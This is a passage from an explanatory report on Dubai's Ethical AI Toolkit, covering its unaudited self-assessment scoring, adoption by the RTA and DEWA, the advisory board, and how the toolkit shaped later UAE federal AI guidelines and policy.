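An employer might even believe its own answer, reasoning that there is nothing to test because the filter isn't given an applicant's nationality. It could write that in the column for explanations. This would be wrong, since an applicant's university can reveal their nationality, but nobody outside the company would read the explanation and object.

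The employer could also influence the score through how it classifies decisions. The description is clear that guidelines for other types of decision do not count. If the employer classified rejecting an applicant as non-significant, it would no longer have to answer the guidelines reserved for significant decisions, and any alerts attached to them would disappear. This wouldn't always raise the score, because the employer might also lose guidelines that it had met, but the classification on the first tab can matter more than many of the later ratings.

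### Nobody checks the answers

Smart Dubai says the tool is for self-assessment only and "will not be audited, checked or regulated during this time", which leaves room for checks later. The office advises against implementing a system until it reaches "a certain level of ethics performance", but an organisation with a score of 30% can still go ahead.

Small differences in how an employer judges its own system can make large differences to the result. If the employer spends an afternoon comparing a few applications and changes its rating for bias testing from "None" to "Partial", its score rises from 63.75% to 81.25% and its only alert disappears. Smart Dubai's explanation of the scoring sets no minimum for "Partial", so it is unclear whether an afternoon's work qualifies. Two honest employers with identical filters could easily end up in different bands.

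According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of practices for building and governing AI, ethical risk assessment could prevent the majority of incidents, but organisations often do it only once and rely on subjective judgement. Dubai's tool is better on the first point, at least in intention, because Smart Dubai wanted teams to think about ethics at every stage, but it does not address the reliance on subjective judgement. Smart Dubai held several usability sessions with people from the city's AI sector and planned to use their feedback to improve the tool, but its February 2020 statement about the sessions mentions no change to the scoring.

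Leaving the answers unchecked can encourage honesty, as long as the score has no consequences. A team that fills in a private questionnaire to find its own mistakes has little reason to lie, and it may admit things it would hide from an inspector. But if a manager demands a minimum percentage, or the company wants to show the result to a customer, the team has a reason to choose "Partial" over "None".

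Andrew Collinge, an adviser to Smart Dubai, wrote in Apolitical that the tool would help people judge their systems "from various ethical angles" and produce a broader evidence base, which the office could use to improve its support. The office also considered adding benchmarks so that organisations could compare their scores. Comparing scores could work well for finding common problems, because if most organisations get an alert for the same guideline, they probably need help with it. Ranking systems by percentage would be much less reliable, because organisations interpret the ratings differently and don't all answer the same guidelines.

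By 2021 Digital Dubai was planning three trials of AI assurance, a term borrowed from accounting for ways third parties can come to trust a system or organisation. It described this as "going further than our existing toolkit". In the employer's case, an outside reviewer could ask to see the bias test and decide whether the test deserved the rating.

### What the percentage measures

Smart Dubai explains on the results page that a score of 100% means only that a system fully meets the minimal set of guidelines for its type of decision, and warns that the score "does NOT mean a system is fully ethical". A hiring filter could honestly score 100% and still leak every applicant's work history, because privacy does not count towards the score. Cities Today therefore went too far in March 2019 when it wrote that the criteria, taken together, "assure an ethical approach".

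Users bear all the consequences of using the tool, and Digital Dubai accepts no responsibility for misuse, according to the responsibility note in the tool's introduction. An open licence lets other governments and companies adapt the tool, as long as they credit Digital Dubai and do not suggest that it endorses what they do. The federal AI Office has published a nearly word-for-word version of Smart Dubai's introduction for its own guidelines. This version keeps the extra weight for "should" guidelines and the statement that nobody will audit the results.

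A later description of the tool, in the United Nations case study, does not match the tool's own introduction. Song writes that the questions assess an organisation's "AI readiness", including the readiness of its data, its technology and the organisation itself, and that the tool recommends ways to become more ready. In the introduction, the tool assesses the ethics of one system, and none of its four parts is about readiness. Song also uses the phrase "ethics level", both just before the passage on readiness and later in the study, so the passage may be a mistake or may describe another questionnaire.

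An organisation can be ready to use AI without using it ethically. For example, an employer with clean data, modern computers and well-trained engineers could still build a hiring filter that rejects people for their nationality and gives them no way to appeal.

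## Who used the toolkit and how it shaped UAE policy

Anyone may use the Ethical AI Toolkit, but the users Smart Dubai could name after the first year were all government agencies. Some turned the voluntary tool into an internal rule. The federal government later reused much of the text in national guidelines, which are also voluntary.

### The advisory board

Smart Dubai's AI Ethics Advisory Board first met on 19 March 2019, ten weeks after the toolkit came out, with Younus Al Nasser as chair. Smart Dubai (2019) listed twelve members. Seven worked for public bodies in Dubai: three for Smart Dubai, and one each for the police, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA), the Dubai Electronic Security Centre and the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government. IBM, Microsoft, Google and the law firm Eversheds Sutherland each had a seat. The twelfth member, Cyrus Hodes, belonged to an expert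 group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

Collinge (2019), the Smart Dubai adviser, called the board "deliberately diverse". Its listed members had different employers, but none represented residents. Smart Dubai's list of organisations consulted on the toolkit also included none that represented residents.

The board's job was to share knowledge, look for policies that could keep up with the technology, and give strategic advice. Al Nasser spoke of "assistance, guidance, and recommendations". Nothing in that remit allowed the board to inspect a system or stop a project. Song nevertheless credits it with a critical role in "overseeing the deployment of ethical AI", while also describing compliance as decentralised, with each organisation responsible for its own. The oversight role seems doubtful, because organisations did not have to show the board their systems.

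Smart Dubai planned three board meetings for 2019. In February 2020, it reported a meeting at which the board settled that year's plans for promoting ethical AI. Digital Dubai said a 2021 board meeting led to a training course for government decision-makers. Song's 2024 study describes the board but cites only its first meeting.

### Eighteen systems in the first year

According to Smart Dubai, agencies had applied the self-assessment tool to 18 AI projects by February 2020. Fifteen belonged to the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), the first agency to adopt the toolkit, and three came from the AI Lab. The count includes no private companies, although Smart Dubai had written the toolkit for them too. Some companies may have completed the self-assessment without reporting it.

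Smart Dubai also counted 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages since the launch, or about 44 a day. People were evidently curious, but a visit can be brief, and a reader who opened several pages was probably counted more than once.

The Lab's three projects raise different ethical problems. Doctors at the Dubai Health Authority need to know how often the emergency-room system misses a patient who is getting worse. Parents using the school finder, which the Lab developed with the city's education regulator, need to know whether it favours some schools. The risk engine for Dubai Customs is the most difficult case, because a trader whose goods it holds up deserves a reason, but the same information could help a smuggler avoid detection. Smart Dubai reported that the Lab had assessed all three projects but published no scores or answers, so outsiders can't tell how the teams dealt with these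 problems.

The Lab's total is also oddly small. Smart Dubai said the Lab used the tool on every project it was developing, but Bin Bishr had written in 2019 that the office was turning 43 ideas into concepts and pilots. Most of the 43 may have stalled, moved to other departments, or been too early to assess.

The RTA's experience is the best evidence that the tool did some good. According to Smart Dubai, the tool "helped identify ethical gaps that had previously gone unnoticed", and staff said they had learned more about transparency and accountability. An agency has little reason to invent gaps in its own systems. But Smart Dubai, which made the tool and was promoting it, did not name the gaps, say whether the RTA had closed any, or give an example of a system the RTA had changed.

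Song later wrote of "widespread adoption and positive outcomes across various sectors". Song's evidence of use is the same 15 RTA projects, three Lab projects and 17,178 visits that Smart Dubai had first announced four years earlier. All five people Song lists as discussion partners worked for Digital Dubai or its data arm, and the reviewer, Okan Geray, was one of the board's original members. The study gives a useful account of the policies but is not an independent check on them.

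### An average of 89.95%

DEWA went further than the RTA and published its average score, which was 89.95% across the 13 systems it had assessed by November 2020, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*.

Most of the 13 deal with equipment. They forecast solar power, control a gas turbine, inspect solar panels or find leaks in water pipes, so a guideline about appeals has little relevance to them. A few deal with people, including the customer-service assistant Rammas and a system for detecting tampering. The tampering system probably looks for customers who interfere with their meters, in which case a mistake could lead to a false accusation.

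The average could hide a very poor result for such a system. If twelve of the systems had scored 95% and the tampering detector about 29%, the average would still have been 89.95%. There is no reason to think this happened, but DEWA did not release the individual scores that would rule it out.

It also set a minimum score for DEWA to count a project as a success. Projects below the minimum would be inspected more closely to find and fix the problem. This is a sensible use of a rough score, since a low result leads to an inquiry rather than a final judgment. The announcement does not give the minimum, which matters because a threshold of 50% would catch far fewer problems than one of 85%.

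DEWA's Innovation and the Future division had developed eight of the 13 systems. Its head, Marwan Bin Haidar, had sat on the advisory board since its first meeting, which may be why DEWA took up the toolkit so thoroughly. He was probably also the closest thing to an outside adviser on these systems, even though he was responsible for most of them.

### How agencies bound themselves

Smart Dubai could only recommend the toolkit, but agency heads could order their staff to use it. The RTA ordered its staff to use it for all AI systems. DEWA based internal policies and quality procedures on it, and planned to assess new, current and recently finished projects.

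Dubai Culture, the city's arts agency, made a broader commitment in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System Policy* (2024), which binds it to follow "the AI Ethics Guidelines" along with UAE law and an AI security policy. The phrase could mean either Dubai's guidelines or the federal ones. The policy is part of a management system built to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Organisations can seek certification against that standard from an outside auditor, which was never an option with the Dubai questionnaire.

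Internal rules like these can work well because engineers are more likely to follow a manager's instructions than guidance on a website. They do much less for the public. An agency can waive its own rules when it is busy, and a driver treated unfairly by an RTA system gains no right to see the assessment.

### What the federal guidelines kept and added

At the board's first meeting, Al Nasser said the goal was an ethical framework "for the use of AI in the UAE", not only in Dubai. The federal guidelines of December 2022 largely achieved this. They have eight principles. Three of the last four, which look like additions, repeat commitments that Smart Dubai made in 2019 but never expanded into guidelines.

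| Federal principle (2022) | Where it appears in the Dubai AI Principles (2019) |
|---|---|
| Fair, accountable, transparent, explainable | The four commitments under Ethics |
| Robust, safe and secure | Both commitments under Security, which reappear as guidelines |
| Human-centred | The commitment under Humanity to human values and benefit to society |
| Sustainable and environmentally friendly | No equivalent |
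| Privacy-preserving | The commitment under Inclusiveness to respect privacy |

The UAE Government therefore mainly added detail. It said that operators should check a system's defences against attack, make sure its results are reproducible and consider insurance against damage. They should also decide who may see personal data and on what conditions. AI systems should nudge people, or steer their behaviour, only with explicit consent, and children need extra protection. Developers should estimate the energy use and carbon emissions from training and running a model, and consider a smaller one.

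The old and new material is sometimes inconsistent. Under the human-centred principle, nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to AI, but the accountability guidelines call only for a human operator to verify them. The guidelines apply only to systems that make or inform significant decisions, whereas Dubai's questionnaire also had a category for non-significant ones. Yet the guidelines advise operators to consider an appeals procedure for non-significant decisions, probably a leftover from a text with a wider scope.

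The AI Office called the federal guidelines "non-binding", as Dubai's had been, even though the federal bibliography includes two binding models, the European Union's proposed AI Act and a New York City law on automated hiring tools. The guidelines also include a warning that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes", which is a fair criticism of any questionnaire, including the federal version of Dubai's.

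### Later policies and the toolkit's present status

In June 2024 the federal cabinet added *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of twelve principles that Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) describes as non-binding. The charter covers many of the same topics as the toolkit, including bias, transparency, accountability and human oversight. It also commits the country to "technological excellence" and "peaceful coexistence with AI", which would be hard for an engineer to test. The charter has no questionnaire or detailed advice, so it cannot replace the toolkit.

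Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities, from April 2025, comes closer to replacing the toolkit. It gives all city departments a single framework based on explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and "proactive regulation" (Dubai Protocol, *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report*, 2025). Explainability was one of the toolkit's four themes, while interoperability, the ability of systems to work together, is an engineering goal. The announcement does not mention the self-assessment tool or any penalty for departments that ignore the policy.

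Departments at least have people to carry out the policy. Dubai named 22 Chief AI Officers in June 2024, and a training programme that Digital Dubai launched in April 2026 has a track to help such officers implement it, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce*.

In October 2025, Dubai's finance department told government entities to give AI contracts only to companies with the Dubai AI Seal, a free certificate for firms licensed in the city. Ignoring the ethical guidelines carries no penalty, but a company without the seal could lose its government customers. However, the criteria for the seal in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* are a company's activities and services, its number of AI specialists, its projects and its partnerships. A large, well-connected firm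 could do well on all of these without ever testing its software for bias.

Digital Dubai's newest framework sorts AI by function, separating systems for staff from systems for the public, and agents that carry out tasks from systems that look up information to answer questions. This helps departments avoid building the same thing twice. It doesn't replace the toolkit's distinction between significant and non-significant decisions, because it would group an agent that renews parking permits with one that rejects benefit claims. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption* mentions "ethical and regulatory frameworks" but not the 2019 toolkit.

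Digital Dubai does not seem to have withdrawn the toolkit. The questionnaire was still online under its name in May 2024, and Latham & Watkins included the Dubai guidelines in its October 2025 survey of UAE rules, without judging whether they work. It is less clear how much anyone uses them. The two official counts add up to 31 assessed systems, all from before the end of 2020. By November 2026, Dubai had more than 90 AI applications running in 20 government entities, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

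### Would a law do more?

Smart Dubai heard the main objection to its approach within months of the launch. Collinge reported that some people thought ethical principles were too broad to mean anything. They wanted governments to drop the principles and teach officials to use good judgement alongside AI. He replied, "We do not necessarily disagree." He wondered whether the office would still be "fixating on our own AI Ethics toolkit" in three years, and thought other policies might work better. In the meantime, publishing the toolkit showed that ethics mattered and that someone was prepared to lead.

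This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, provided better policies follow. The 2021 training course was close to what the critics wanted, and Digital Dubai planned trials of outside assurance the same year. The federal guidelines extended the text to the whole country and filled gaps in it, but organisations can ignore them as easily as they could ignore Dubai's, which was the critics' central complaint.

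In June 2024, Saeed Al Falasi, director of the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which promotes AI in the city's government, told Zawya that nobody would abide by a framework unless it became law. "This is exactly where we're heading toward," he added, and he expected "something very soon". The policy for government entities came out in 2025, but it is not a law.

Al Falasi's "nobody" is too strong, since the RTA and DEWA both adopted the toolkit without a law requiring it. But both are government agencies whose managers wanted it. The claim fits private companies better, and none of the 31 assessments came from one.

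The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own legal system, has had a binding rule on automated decisions since 2020, when it passed a data protection law. According to HSF Kramer, the law protects people against fully automated decisions with legal or other serious consequences and lets them demand a manual review. The Dubai guidelines only recommend a way to challenge such decisions. The district also has a commissioner who issues decisions and imposes sanctions. Bin Bishr was still saying in February 2020 that the field was too immature for fixed rules, but the district evidently thought it could legislate a right to human review that year.

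Al Falasi's point about legal force needs an addition, because a framework also needs someone to enforce it. The UAE's federal personal data law came into force in January 2022, but in June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply it. No regulator was clearly responsible for enforcing it against private companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). A company could therefore ignore the law almost as safely as a voluntary guideline.

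Dubai has set its strictest AI requirements in fields where a mistake can injure someone. A 2023 law requires a licence from the RTA to run a driverless vehicle on the city's roads. The RTA can inspect the vehicle, and operators can be liable for damage. The health authority's AI policy requires independent validation and allows AI to support clinical decisions but not replace them. These requirements go well beyond a self-assessment, and Dubai introduced them without waiting for a general law on AI.

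The UAE still had no such law in mid-2026, according to Al Tamimi's *UAE Establishes New Federal Authority for AI and Data* (2026). In June the government merged the AI Office, which had issued the 2022 guidelines, into a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data under Omar Al Olama, the AI minister. The new authority's tasks include developing legislation, according to Ata's *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda* (2026).

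In October a columnist was still asking who reviews an algorithm's decision and who is responsible when it is wrong. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تكتب قانون المستقبل* (2026) shares Bin Bishr's earlier concern about rigid rules for a fast-moving technology, but concludes that the country needs flexible legislation, with separate duties for developers, operators and users. The new authority may eventually draft similar legislation, though Al Tamimi thinks it could equally choose sector-specific rules or another set of voluntary standards.
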